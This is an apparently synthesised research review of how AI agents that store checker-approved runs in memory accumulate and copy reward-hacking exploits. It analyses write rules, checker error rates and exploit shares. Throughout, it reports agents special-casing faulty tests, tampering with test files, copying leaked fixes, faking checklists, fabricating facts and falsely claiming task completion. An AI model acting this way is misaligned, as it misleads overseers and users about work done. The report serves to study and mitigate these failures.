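# How AI agents that learn from stored successes come to repeat shortcuts and rule-breaking

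## How agents store and reuse their own successes

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a command line, to work through a task over many steps. The model's weights, the numbers set during training, do not change between tasks, so an agent with no record of earlier tasks starts each one afresh. Fang, Isahagian and colleagues (2026) call this "amnesia" in *Trajectory-Informed Memory Generation for Self-Improving Agent Systems*.

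The usual remedy is agent memory, a store outside the model's weights that holds past trajectories, or lessons drawn from them, for use on later tasks. A trajectory is the full record of one attempt at a task, including the instruction, the agent's actions, what it observed and the result. Most memory systems prioritize successful attempts, so they need a checker to decide which attempts succeeded. The checker may be a set of software tests, a program that inspects the final state, a language model acting as judge, or a user's rating. The checker's verdict is saved with the trajectory as its success label.

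Checkers make mistakes, and agents sometimes pass them without doing the task. A run in which an agent cheated can then enter memory as a good example, and agents may copy it in later runs. How serious this is depends on how the memory works, what the label measures and how agents treat the examples they retrieve.

### The loop

*A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng et al., 2025) describes the general process as a function that takes the current agent, its latest trajectory and the feedback on that trajectory, and returns a changed agent. The change may affect the agent's model weights, its tools, the way its parts fit together, or its context, meaning its prompts and memory. When only the memory changes, the loop has four steps: retrieve, act, judge and write.

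*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) defines the memory as a list of pairs, each holding a past query (the task instruction) and the execution that answered it. When a new query arrives, the system first retrieves the K pairs whose queries most resemble it. A common way to measure resemblance is to turn each query into a vector and compute the angle between vectors. K is small; in the study, an agent for hospital records retrieved four past cases and a driving agent retrieved one. The system adds the retrieved pairs to the model's prompt as worked examples. The agent then carries out the new task, and the checker evaluates the result.

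The last step is to write. The condition under which a record enters memory is the write rule, and Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *TAME*, give the common version as a formula:

Mₜ₊₁ = Mₜ ∪ {(qₜ, sₜ) | rₜ > δ}

Here Mₜ is the memory before task t, qₜ is the query, sₜ is the strategy that guided the attempt, rₜ is the task reward (the checker's score) and δ is a threshold. The symbol ∪ means that the new pair is added to the existing set. With a pass-or-fail checker, the reward is 1 or 0. If δ is 0.5, a pass adds the pair and a fail leaves the memory unchanged.

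The formula sets only a minimum reward. Cheng and colleagues call this criterion one-sided because it puts no condition on how the agent earned its score. They connect this gap with memory misevolution, their term for behaviour that worsens as an agent accumulates experience in memory.

There are still good reasons to filter by success. Xiong and colleagues ran the hospital-records agent under four memory policies, starting from the same 100 records. The agent answered 16.9% of queries correctly with a frozen memory and 13.0% when it stored every new run, right or wrong. Accuracy rose to 31.4% when a language model decided which runs to keep, and to 38.9% when only runs that matched the known correct answer were kept. The driving agent, however, succeeded 40.5% of the time with a frozen memory and 37.0% with the language model as filter, so an imperfect checker did worse than adding nothing.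 Only the strict filter improved on the frozen memory, with a success rate of 50.9%.

### What the memory holds and who labels it

The most literal design stores whole trajectories. In *Beyond Retrieval*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a bank of 623 successful runs from three test environments: WebArena (websites), WorkArena (office work) and AppWorld (everyday apps). Each environment has its own program that checks the end state, and only runs that passed this check entered the bank. Each record contains the instruction, the observations and actions in order, the tool calls with their results, and the verdict. It may also include detours and failed attempts from earlier in the run, because the program checks only the end state.

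A second design distils successful runs into reusable procedures, which Wang, Mao and colleagues (2024) call workflows in *Agent Workflow Memory*. A language model reads one or more successful runs, picks out sub-tasks likely to recur and replaces the particulars with placeholders, so that "dry cat food" becomes a slot for any product. Each workflow has a short description and a series of steps, and each step records the state of the page, the agent's reasoning and the action. Later workflows can build on earlier ones, as when a workflow for finding a place by name on a map became the first part of another for finding its zip code. When the system runs without human-annotated examples, a language model labels each run 1 for success or 0 for failure, and the system makes workflows only from runs labelled 1.

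*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) stores strategies instead of the raw record of each run. Each item has a title, a one-sentence description and some distilled reasoning. Successful runs provide strategies to follow, and failed runs provide pitfalls to avoid. An AI judge without access to the correct answers labels each run a success or a failure. On a set of shopping tasks, its labels matched the true outcome 72.7% of the time.

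Ouyang and colleagues simulated judges of different quality by flipping true labels at random. The agent's success rate hardly changed as the judge's accuracy varied between 70% and 90%. This suggests that the agent can tolerate random labelling errors, but it is much weaker evidence about cheating, where every error labels a failure as a success and the mislabelled attempts may share a method that a later agent can reuse.

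Fang and colleagues' system, which stores short tips, labels the outcome of a run using a benchmark's verdict when one exists. Otherwise, it infers the outcome from the agent's own reflections during the run.

Ouyang and colleagues also compared the designs on the same WebArena tasks. They used Synapse, an earlier system, as the design that stores whole trajectories. The figures are percentages of tasks completed.

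| System | What it stores | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | Nothing | 40.5 | 46.7 | 41.7 |
| Synapse | Whole trajectories | 42.1 | 47.7 | 42.6 |
| Agent Workflow Memory | Workflows | 44.1 | 47.6 | 40.8 |
| ReasoningBank | Strategies from successes and failures | 48.8 | 53.9 | 46.3 |

The gains from storing successes alone are modest here, and with Claude 3.7 Sonnet the workflows did slightly worse than no memory. More recent results are larger. Li and colleagues tested the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 2,391 tasks, each a variation on one that the bank already covered. Average success was 38.4% without memory, 51.6% with one full past trajectory in the prompt, and 62.3% when the system first rewrote that trajectory as a short note for the task at hand. The note also cut average tool calls from 24.6 to 16.7. Fang and colleagues report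 gains of up to 14.3 percentage points on AppWorld tasks that were not used to build the memory. These gains are attractive to developers because they require no retraining.

"Success" in all these figures means a checker accepted the result. Li and colleagues state that they did not measure policy violations or irreversible side effects from reused trajectories. If an agent learned from a memory how to get past a weak checker, a test using the same checker would record an improvement.

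### Reward hacking and where it persists

Getting past a weak checker is called reward hacking, which *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) defines as obtaining a high reward by exploiting weaknesses in the evaluation process instead of accomplishing the intended task. An exploit is a particular way of doing this. A common exploit in programming is special-casing, where the agent writes code that gives the expected answers for the visible tests but does not solve the general problem.

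*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), distinguishes the true objective, r*, from the proxy reward, r̃. The true objective captures what the developers want, and nobody observes it directly. The proxy reward is the score that the checker computes. Because the proxy reduces a complicated goal to a single score, it gives the same score to quite different behaviour. For example, a valid proof and a fabricated one may both earn full marks. Reward hacking occurs when optimisation shifts a model towards outputs that raise r̃ and lower r*.

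The best-known place where the resulting habit persists is the model's weights. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained four open-weight models on programming problems by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward, using an evaluator with known loopholes. When the prompt described those loopholes, the pass rate on this evaluator rose during training, while the pass rate on a stricter one stayed near zero. Thaman compared two finished models with the same architecture and the same initial training. DeepSeek-V3, which learned its later behaviour mainly from examples, used exploits in 0.6% of runs, compared with 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which learned by reinforcement. The comparison points to later training as the source of the difference, but it cannot isolate reinforcement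 learning as the cause because the two models differ in all of that training.

In 2024 researchers found that reward hacking could also arise from feedback within a single task, while the model's weights stayed fixed. Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, had GPT-3.5 both revise and judge an essay over five rounds. The model's scores rose well above those of human raters and stayed there, while the human scores fell in the last round. GPT-4 showed a weaker version of the effect. Later that year McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024), in *Honesty to Subterfuge*, let models see their reward after each attempt, reflect on it and try again. One task rewarded the model for editing a checklist so that unfinished work looked complete. GPT-4o-mini never did this in 10,000 single attempts, but when it could reflect and retry, it did so in 2%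 of its series of attempts. The rate for other models went as high as 97%. The task offered no honest way to earn a high reward, so the 97% is a poor guide to how often models would do this in ordinary work.

This in-context reward hacking still occurs in newer models. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *COBALT*, gave such models wrong test results during programming tasks and found that the models sometimes abandoned a correct program to satisfy the faulty test. In these experiments, the behaviour lasted only within the context window, the text that the model can read at one time, and did not carry over to a new task.

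An agent with memory can store an exploit it discovers during one task and retrieve it as an example on the next, without any change to its weights. This differs from reward hacking in training, and also from memory poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful records. Hu and colleagues observed exploits passing between agents through shared memory with no attacker involved, although the agents that introduced them had learned to use exploits in training. Cheng and colleagues started with empty memories and harmless tasks, and still found that agents became less trustworthy overall as the memories filled. A stored exploit is in one respect easier to deal with than a trained one, because a developer can read the record and delete it, but later runs may already have saved their own copies.

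### One wrong test

Suppose a coding agent receives a problem with a file of tests, and one test expects the wrong value, so every correct program fails it. Under its instructions, the agent must not special-case test inputs, and must stop and explain if it cannot complete the task as specified. The agent special-cases the faulty test anyway. All visible tests pass, and the system accepts the submission.

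In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents this task, using problems from ImpossibleBench, a published set in which one test is deliberately wrong. Agents working alone broke the rule 7% of the time. When told in the prompt that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 lone agents broke it. None of these agents had seen an earlier exploit, so an agent can produce the first bad record without a bad example to copy.

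In Vaid's team experiments, agents read one another's submissions in a shared file. If an agent instead had a lasting memory with the write rule above, it would store any run with a reward of 1, because that reward exceeds the threshold. The stored runs would include false successes, which are trajectories labeled as successes although the agent did not do the intended task.

A later agent would see different things depending on what the memory stores. A whole trajectory includes both the instruction against special-casing and the code that violated it, so a careful reader could notice the conflict. A workflow might keep the steps but lose the prohibition, because distillation removes task-specific details. A strategy might keep only the advice to compare the program's output with the expected values and adjust the program until they match. That advice is sensible when the tests are right,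 and a later agent could not tell from it that the earlier run had broken an instruction.

A single false success in a large store does little harm. For it to become a spreading habit, four premises must hold:

1. The checker passes exploits, so that runs like this one receive a success label. Hidden tests that the agent cannot see might catch the special case and keep the record out.
2. Agents that retrieve the record copy the exploit. They could instead take only the honest parts, or recognise the cheat and report the faulty test. Copying is at least possible: in Vaid's team experiment, 94% of agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat went on to cheat.
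3. The copying reaches new tasks. Retrieval favours similar queries, so the record may return only for near-repeats of the original problem, and many other problems have no faulty test to exploit.
4. The exploit share grows. This is the fraction of success-labelled records in memory that contain an exploit, and Hu and colleagues derive conditions under which a small share rises or falls.

Each premise needs its own evidence. For example, agents might copy an accepted exploit nearly every time they see one, yet the share of exploits in memory could still fall because honest successes are stored too. Hu and colleagues saw a similar effect when agents passed code down a chain. Across the full set of tasks, genuine solutions generally reduced the share of exploits, but exploits persisted most where tasks were hard and genuine solutions were scarce.

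## What a success label does and does not certify

An exploit can spread through memory only if a checker first labels it a success. That label means only that whatever the checker examined met the checker's condition, such as tests passing or a customer giving a good rating. The agent may still have failed at the task, or done it in a way that its instructions forbade.

### Kinds of bad success

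Some bad runs are labelled successes because the agent used an exploit. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, lists exploits such as altering the evaluation system, recovering hidden answers and using gaps between what the task requires and what its checks test. Its auditors counted an exploit attempt only when the agent's commands showed that intent, because models differ greatly in how much of their reasoning they reveal.

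A checker can also mistakenly pass a run in which the agent tried to do the task and failed. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) audited 3,810 passing runs from five agent benchmarks and found both exploits and mistaken passes. Their AI judges marked a pass as unearned if the solution did not reflect the ability the task was meant to test. They marked it as a violation only if the run also showed that there was a concrete way around the evaluation, that the agent knowingly pursued it, and that this affected the grade or was intended to.

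In one violation, an agent tuned its output to match a leaked fragment of the correct answer. In one unearned pass that was not a violation, an agent wrote seven working tests but put them in a new file, although the grading criteria required an existing one. In another, a web page returned only its opening words, and the agent presented details that were not on the page as verified facts. That was probably fabrication, but nothing in the run showed that the agent was trying to exploit a weakness in the grading.

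Exploits and checker mistakes both produce false successes, but when an agent breaks a rule and still achieves the required result, the success label is correct about that result. Labels can therefore stay accurate while an agent's conduct gets worse. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes a coding agent that acknowledged a rule against changing the tests and then added a new file to them. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) examined 58 customer-service runs with a perfect score and found at least one procedural violation in 48 of them. Many of the violations were minor, such as sending the user a message and calling a tool in the same turn, so the figure is a poor measure of serious misconduct. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) calls this general kind of result "corrupt success".

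A more accurate check of the final result can remove false successes from memory, but it will not remove runs that broke a rule and still reached the correct result.

### Hard cases

Some records are difficult to classify because the agent's code works but was copied from an existing fix. Software projects keep a history of every change, and benchmarks that reuse old bugs sometimes leave the later history in place, so an agent can find the fix there. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* reports that Cursor, a coding-tool company, audited 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of real bugs. In 63% of the successful runs, the agent had retrieved the known fix, more often from the public web than from the project's history.

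Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page treats reading the human solution as cheating, and before each run the organisation deletes all project history later than the original bug report. Jain points out that searching a project's history is also normal engineering work, and that some evaluations are meant to measure it. How to classify a copied fix therefore depends on the task's instructions and purpose. If a developer wants a bug fixed and sets no limits, copying an existing fix is an honest success. If the developer has forbidden outside sources, it is a rule-breaking success. On a benchmark meant to measure whether the agent can work out a fix, it is an exploit.

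Agents may also retrieve existing fixes when they do not need them. After Cursor blocked access to the history and most of the internet, Opus 4.8's score fell about 14 points, from 87.1% to 73.0%. If every retrieved fix had been necessary, the score would have fallen about 55 points. The model could apparently have solved most of these tasks without retrieving a fix, but a memory built from the original runs would still contain the lookups.

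Suppose a customer-service agent grants a refund that the customer neither needed nor qualified for, and the customer responds with a top rating. If the rating is the checker, this is an exploit, because the company wanted complaints settled within its refund policy. If the policy allowed goodwill refunds, the run would be a success that cost the company money. The agent may have meant well, and under the criteria of Luo and colleagues, the lack of intent would probably keep the run from counting as a violation. Intent matters for judging a model's honesty, but it makes little difference to memory, because a later agent retrieves a record in which a refund led to a top rating, whatever the reason for the refund.

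A third agent skips a slow test despite instructions to run it. Its code is correct and would have passed, so this is a rule-breaking success. If a later agent copies the skip but its own code is wrong, the missing test hides the failure, and the new record is a false success.

Auditors differ on what counts as a violation, which makes published rates hard to compare. *OWE-Bench* counts exploit attempts even if the agent later reversed them or the environment blocked them. The judges in BAITBENCH, a benchmark described below, counted a forbidden look at the test answers only if the submitted solution relied on it. The broader count seems more useful for a memory that stores whole trajectories, because a later agent can still read an abandoned attempt.

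### The exploit share of what gets stored

Even if an agent rarely cheats, a large share of its stored successes can come from cheating. The following formula is original to this report, and its inputs are illustrative.

Let e be the fraction of runs in which the agent attempts an exploit, p_e the fraction of those runs that pass the checker, and p_h the fraction of honest runs that pass. Out of N runs, the checker passes e·p_e·N exploits and (1−e)·p_h·N honest attempts. If the write rule stores every pass, the exploit share x is

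x = e·p_e / (e·p_e + (1−e)·p_h)

In 1,000 runs with e = 5% and p_e = 1, memory receives 50 exploits. A pass rate of 1 is reasonable for an exploit already known to work, since a fixed set of tests that accepts it once will normally accept it again. On easy tasks with p_h = 0.8, memory also receives 760 honest successes, and x is about 6%. On hard tasks with p_h = 0.1, it receives only 95 honest successes, and x is about 34%. The agent cheats equally often in both cases, but exploits make up a larger share of memory on hard tasks because there are fewer honest successes.

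The same relation is easier to interpret as odds:

x / (1−x) = [e / (1−e)] × [p_e / p_h]

The odds that a stored record contains an exploit equal the odds that any run contains one, multiplied by the ratio of the exploits' pass rate to that of honest work. Storing only successful runs therefore lowers the share of exploits only if exploits pass less often than honest work. If they pass equally often, exploits are as common in memory as among all runs, and if they pass more often, they are more common in memory.

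A checker can therefore make the problem worse by rejecting valid runs. *AgentRewardBench* (2025), which has expert labels for more than 1,300 web-agent trajectories, found that rule-based checks tend to reject many valid runs. If such a checker cut p_h on the easy tasks from 0.8 to 0.4 and still passed every exploit, x would rise from 6% to 12%.

An average over the whole memory can hide this. If the 1,000 easy runs and 1,000 hard runs share one store, it holds 955 records, about 10% of which contain exploits. The hard tasks supply only 15% of the records but half of the exploits. Retrieval by similarity will tend to give an agent with a hard task records from other hard tasks. If the agent draws four of these at random, the number that Xiong and colleagues' hospital-records agent retrieved, the chance that at least one contains an exploit is about 82%, compared with about 22% for four records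 from easy tasks.

Two simplifications probably make the formula optimistic. It holds e constant, but hacking became more common as difficulty rose in Hack-Verifiable TextArena, an environment built to make exploits detectable. It also counts every passing run without an exploit as honest, including runs that passed only because of a checker error.

*Maco-RL* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Huawei, reports both e and x for a model in training. The team used reinforcement learning on several kinds of task, including CodeWorld, where an agent builds software features from written requirements and must pass all the required tests. Some environments still contained copies of the target code. In one early training run, agents exploited these leaks in 12.33% of all CodeWorld trajectories but in 42.84% of those that earned a reward. By the odds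 formula, trajectories that exploited a leak earned a reward about 5.3 times as often as the others.

Zhang and colleagues screened 3,122 new CodeWorld tasks by giving a model eight attempts at each, and it never succeeded on 2,566 of them. They later removed the leaks they had identified and protected the test files from tampering. The experiment used no agent memory, and training changed the model's weights throughout. But if a memory had stored every rewarded run, 43% of its CodeWorld entries would have been copied solutions.

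### How often agents attempt exploits

The most direct measurements of e come from environments where cheating is optional and researchers know in advance what it would look like. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) uses three machine-learning tasks built from artificial data. In two, the agent had to predict a number. Honest modelling could recover part of the pattern, but the agent could get the rest only by looking up related or nearly identical cases that the researchers had planted in the training data. The lookup improved the score on a public test set and failed on a hidden set that had no such matches. In the third task the answers were coin flips, so the honest outcome was to report that there was nothing to learn.

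Two AI judges read each run, along with its public and hidden scores, and decided whether the submitted solution was reward hacking. They agreed 93.6% of the time. Each of seven agents faced 180 task instances, half with an extra rule in the prompt that warned against data leakage and similar shortcuts. The figures below are percentages of runs judged to be reward hacking.

| Agent | Without the rule | With the rule |
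|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.9 | 73.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.9 | 65.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.8 | 62.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.1 | 58.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 62.2 | 37.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.1 | 59.4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 20.5 | 21.1 |
| All agents | 60.2 | 54.0 |

The rate was 57.1% across both conditions. The rule lowered the rate by only 6.2 points, and GPT-5.4 accounted for most of the change. Asking agents to assess the validity of each experiment as they logged it did not help either. The rate was 55.6% without this step and 56.3% with it. Kimi K2.5's overall rate is misleadingly low because it logged no experiments in more than half of its runs. Its rate was 46.8% in the runs where it logged at least one.

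A rate of 57% is far too high to use as a general value of e, since every task contained a planted temptation. The results on difficulty are mixed. Hacking fell from 70.7% of runs with 100 rows of data to 47.9% with 100,000, which fits the idea that agents cheat less when honest modelling is easier. Yet the coin-flip task, where honest work could achieve nothing, had the lowest rate, at 16.3%, partly because the judges excused agents that looked at the test answers without building them into the solution.

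On the prediction tasks, the lookup could beat any honest solution on the public score. A memory system that stored only runs scoring above the best honest score would therefore store only exploits. A later reader could not rely on the agents' own commentary to flag the problem, either. Most agents showed some awareness of the shortcut in the runs where they used it, but DeepSeek V4 Pro described it as a successful strategy in 77.9% of its hacking runs and questioned its validity in 1.1%. A memory system that extracts strategies from such commentary could easily record the shortcut as advice.

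These rates can change sharply between newer models from the same company. Luo and colleagues examined SWE-bench Pro tasks that the models had passed and counted a task if any passing attempt was a violation. The rate rose from 24% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 73% for Claude Fable 5, then fell to 11% for Fable 5.1. Among OpenAI's models, it reached 68% for GPT-5.6-Sol and fell to 0% for GPT-6 Astra. Because the audit covered only passing runs, these figures are closer to x than to e.

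The fall can't yet be credited to better-behaved models, because Luo and colleagues did not equalise access to the internet and version history across the tests. They say that a change of configuration might have contributed. The environment matters a great deal. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line tasks, no Anthropic model in the comparison, including Fable 5, exceeded 5%.

### How often checkers accept failures

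A checker's false-positive rate is the fraction of failed runs that it accepts. Its precision is the fraction of accepted runs that really succeeded, so if a memory stores every accepted run, one minus the precision is the fraction of stored runs that actually failed.

*VeriCUA* (2026) reports both for agents that operate a phone or computer. It compares an AI judge that reads screenshots with a checker made of automatically generated tests (figures in percent).

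| Environment | AI judge: false-positive rate | AI judge: precision | Generated tests: false-positive rate | Generated tests: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld (phone apps) | 15.4 | 79.3 | 16.9 | 77.8 |
| OSWorld (desktop tasks) | 27.9 | 68.2 | 25.9 | 70.6 |
| ScienceBoard (scientific software) | 24.8 | 42.9 | 21.7 | 50.9 |

The AI judge had a slightly lower false-positive rate on ScienceBoard than on OSWorld, but much lower precision, because the ScienceBoard tasks were harder. The reported figures imply that agents actually succeeded in about 44% of OSWorld runs and 24% of ScienceBoard runs. ScienceBoard had fewer real successes, so failures made up 57% of the runs the judge accepted there. The same arithmetic determines the exploit share, with exploits in place of ordinary mistakes.

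The paper's system inspects the application before selecting what to check. It reduced the false-positive rate to 7.7% on AndroidWorld and 13.9% on OSWorld, although it abstained on about a fifth of the runs.

Other studies find a similar range. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) measured false-positive rates of at least 45% for the judge from WebVoyager, a web-agent benchmark, and at least 22% for a later judge called WebJudge. The paper's own verifier had a rate close to zero. Giving the older judges the same underlying model helped only modestly, so most of the gain came from the judge's design. In *OpenComputer* (2026), hard-coded checking programs matched human verdicts on 113 of 120 tasks, compared with 95 for an AI judge. The programs can inspect the application's data directly, while the judge has to infer it from screenshots.

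Programs that check success also have gaps. *SWE-ABS* (2026) reports that a correct patch must pass the developers' tests, but a wrong one may pass too, because the tests never run the affected code or check its behaviour only superficially. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) sampled 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and, for 28.5% of them, found an incorrect patch that passed the tests. Among tasks that people had rated equally difficult, models passed those with weak tests 14 percentage points more often. Wrong patches presumably account for some of that gap.

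Review by the original projects' maintainers is a stricter check than passing the tests. METR, an evaluation organisation, asked maintainers to review AI-written patches that had passed the tests for 95 SWE-bench Verified issues, and found that the maintainers would not merge many of them (*Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main*, 2026). Maintainers can reject working code for its quality, so a rejected patch is not always a false success.

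Where no external checker exists, a memory system may rely on the agent's own account, as Fang and colleagues' system sometimes does. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) suggests this is risky. In customer-service simulations, agents claimed to have completed the task in 3% of failed runs in one domain and 45–48% in others. AI judges were poor at catching these claims and appeared to respond to confident closing language.

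These errors can arise by accident, but an agent can also learn to cause them. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) tested two verifiers on 450 hand-labelled runs of a simulated phone assistant. A plain AI judge had a precision of 0.53, so nearly half of the runs it accepted were failures. A structured verifier had a precision of 0.99. It compares each action that changes something with a reference solution and uses an AI judge only for flexible content such as message text.

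Froger and colleagues also used an early version of the structured verifier as the reward in reinforcement learning. On search tasks, where the verifier had only the final answer to check, the agent learned to fill its message with increasingly complex, code-like text that contained no useful information, and the AI judge inside the verifier accepted it. The team stopped this by adding a check on the message's style.

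The high precision and the successful exploit are compatible because the hand-labelled runs came from agents attempting the benchmark, not from one trained against the verifier. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) notes more generally that a judge's error rates can depend on the trajectories it reads, so they may not carry over from one agent to another. An agent also changes as its memory fills with accepted runs, so a developer who measured the judge's accuracy while the memory was empty would need to measure it again later.

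### Inside a successful record

Even when the checker is right about the result, its success label applies to the whole record of the run, most of which it has not examined. In the bank of 623 trajectories that Li and colleagues built, every run had passed its environment's check of the final state. The records can still contain wrong turns, failed attempts, and names, file paths and dates that were valid only for the original task.

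The choice of tasks also affects what such a bank contains. Li and colleagues ran an agent without memory several times on each candidate family of tasks and kept the families that produced both successes and failures. This is sensible, since memory cannot add much on trivial tasks, and tasks that nobody solves provide no successes to store. But it removes the easiest tasks, where exploits would make up the smallest share of successes. It would also keep a family that no run could solve honestly if an exploit sometimes passed. The selection could therefore raise the share of exploits in the bank, but the study does not report how many records contain them.

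In an extreme case from Zhang and colleagues' office-automation tasks, a lenient AI grader gave full marks to a run in which the system had rejected 90 malformed tool calls over 144 turns. Two training steps later, all 256 office trajectories used for training contained such rejections, which affected 94.3% of the agent's turns. The reward soon collapsed. Training remained stable only after the researchers began ending each run, with zero reward, at its first malformed call. An agent that learned from stored runs instead would not have changed its weights in this way, but it would have stored the original run with the highest possible score.

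A checker that reads the whole record can often find evidence of bad steps. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, inserted faults into correct customer-support runs and showed an AI judge only the request and the final reply. On four types of fault that left the reply unchanged, the judge flagged between 34% and 76% of the faulty runs. It flagged the clean versions just as often, because the text it saw was the same, so these rates don't show that it detected the faults. When Mohammadi told the same model to check each step, it caught every fault of these types and raised no false alarms on 100 clean runs.

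## Why agents copy a stored exploit

A stored exploit affects later work only if the agents that retrieve it act on it. Memory is useful because language models imitate the examples in their prompts, and they can imitate a bad example as easily as a good one. But copying an exploit usually means breaking an instruction, so evidence that agents follow ordinary records is not enough to show that they will copy exploits.

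### How closely agents follow their records

When a new task closely resembles the task in a retrieved record, the agent's output tends to resemble the recorded output too. Xiong and colleagues call this general tendency experience-following. They measured it in three agents, running mostly on GPT-4o-mini. One writes code to answer clinicians' questions about hospital records, one predicts a car's path over the next few seconds, and one uses the features of network traffic to choose among 34 types of attack.

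For the hospital-records agent, the team measured the similarity between tasks by the angle between their text vectors, and the similarity between outputs with a program that detects plagiarised code. They tracked running averages of both measures over a long series of tasks. As the memory grew and supplied closer matches to new tasks, the agent's programs also became more similar to the stored ones. The other two agents showed similar patterns, and so did the driving agent when it ran on GPT-4o or DeepSeek-V3.

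This correlation is weaker evidence of copying than it looks, because similar questions often have similar correct answers. An agent that ignored its memory and answered correctly would also produce programs like the recorded ones. The paper's appendix describes the driving measure as a comparison between the predicted path and the correct path, which would make it a measure of accuracy rather than of copying.

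A better test is to change the records and see whether behaviour changes. Xiong and colleagues did this once, by adding random errors to the driving agent's starting memory. The agent's performance dropped within 500 tasks, although the memory received no new records.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, ran many such tests on four memory systems and nine sets of tasks. They tested both raw experience, which is whole past trajectories, and condensed experience, which is the summaries and lessons a system distils from those trajectories. When they blanked out the raw trajectories, shuffled their steps or swapped in trajectories from unrelated tasks, success fell on most tasks, and it fell most with blank or unrelated trajectories. When they corrupted the condensed lessons, or replaced them with irrelevant advice or strings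 of symbols, success usually changed very little.

The pattern also held in ReasoningBank, where agents get only lessons, so trajectories drawing attention away from the lessons can't fully explain it. Removing the lessons lowered success on web tasks, but replacing their content with symbols made little difference. Zhao and colleagues found the same asymmetry with newer models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro. The main exception was factual question answering, where the models already knew enough that neither trajectories nor lessons mattered much.

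If the same holds for exploits, agents are more likely to copy one from a whole trajectory than from a general lesson. But Li and colleagues got larger gains from a short note written for the task at hand than from a full trajectory, so agents evidently do use condensed text when it is specific enough. Condensed lessons can also do harm. Zhao and colleagues looked at web tasks that an agent completed without lessons but failed with them. For Gemini 2.5 Flash on map tasks, half of these failures came from premature conclusions, where the agent skipped a check or stopped early because a lesson had led it to expect a particular result.

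### Errors that persist in memory

If agents follow their records and then store the results, an error can pass from one record to the next. Xiong and colleagues measured this error propagation by comparing the driving agent with a second version that retrieved the same examples, but with the correct path in each instead of the one the agent had produced.

The twin did better from the start. Its lead grew as tasks accumulated when the agent stored every run or let a language model choose which runs to keep. When the agent stored only runs close to the correct path, it gradually caught up and moved ahead after roughly 2,000 tasks. This strict filter still let through small errors, because no predicted path is perfect, but they did not build up in the same way.

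The write rule matters more for some tasks than for others. The driving agent succeeded 32.5% of the time when it stored every run, well below its rate with a frozen memory. The network-traffic agent scored about 60% whether it stored every run or kept its memory frozen, and 63.3% with the strict filter.

Xiong and colleagues also tried deleting records. The simplest rule removed records that the agent had rarely retrieved. This usually cost less than two percentage points and made the memory much smaller. With the strict filter, the hospital-records agent did slightly better with 302 records than with 1,012. A second rule removed records that had a poor history as examples:

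delete record i if nᵢ > n and (Φ₁ + Φ₂ + … + Φₙᵢ) / nᵢ ≤ β

Here nᵢ is the number of times the agent has retrieved record i, n is a minimum number of retrievals, each Φ is the checker's score on a task that used the record, and β is a threshold. The same checker decided which records to add and delete. The figures below are percentages of tasks completed correctly.

| Agent | Strict checker, no deletion | Strict checker, deletion by history | AI checker, no deletion | AI checker, deletion by history |
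|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital records | 38.9 | 42.7 | 31.4 | 32.0 |
| Driving | 50.9 | 51.8 | 37.0 | 34.0 |
| Network traffic | 63.3 | 67.7 | 60.7 | 53.1 |

Deleting records based on their history helped all three agents when the checker was accurate. With an AI checker, it hurt two of them because the checker sometimes misjudged results and removed useful records.

This rule would probably keep an exploit in memory. Suppose β is 0.7, the value Xiong and colleagues used for the hospital-records agent with the strict checker. If the checker passes an exploit every time an agent copies it, the exploit's record averages 1 and stays. A record of an honest solution to a hard type of task, where agents succeed three times in ten even with the record's help, averages 0.3 and is deleted. Deleting such records would raise the share of exploits in the memory.

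The errors in this study were ordinary mistakes that no instruction told the agents to avoid, whereas agents that copy an exploit often do so despite an instruction against it.

### Seeing one accepted exploit

Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to test whether they would copy an exploit that broke an explicit rule. Before running each experiment, Vaid committed its design, sample size, main outcome and analysis code to a repository.

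The tasks were the faulty-test problems from ImpossibleBench, where an honest agent must either fail one visible test or abort. Team members shared a record of the code each had submitted in the previous round. Most versions labelled each submission accepted or rejected, with a sentence explaining that the system accepted code that passed the visible tests.

A submission counted as cheating if it passed the faulty test by naming particular test inputs, adjusting a value to satisfy the test or changing the test file. A submission counted as honest if the agent had found a general formula that happened to fit all the visible tests. A program flagged likely cases of cheating, and language models that were not shown the experimental condition read every flagged submission.

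In one experiment, teams of 4 and 16 agents worked through three rounds with no planted exploit. In the first round, when the shared record was still empty, 33% of agents cheated. The 94% copying rate among agents that saw a teammate's accepted exploit is harder to interpret if it comes from live teams like these. In such teams, agents see an exploit only on problems where a teammate has already managed to cheat, and those problems may be easier to cheat on than others.

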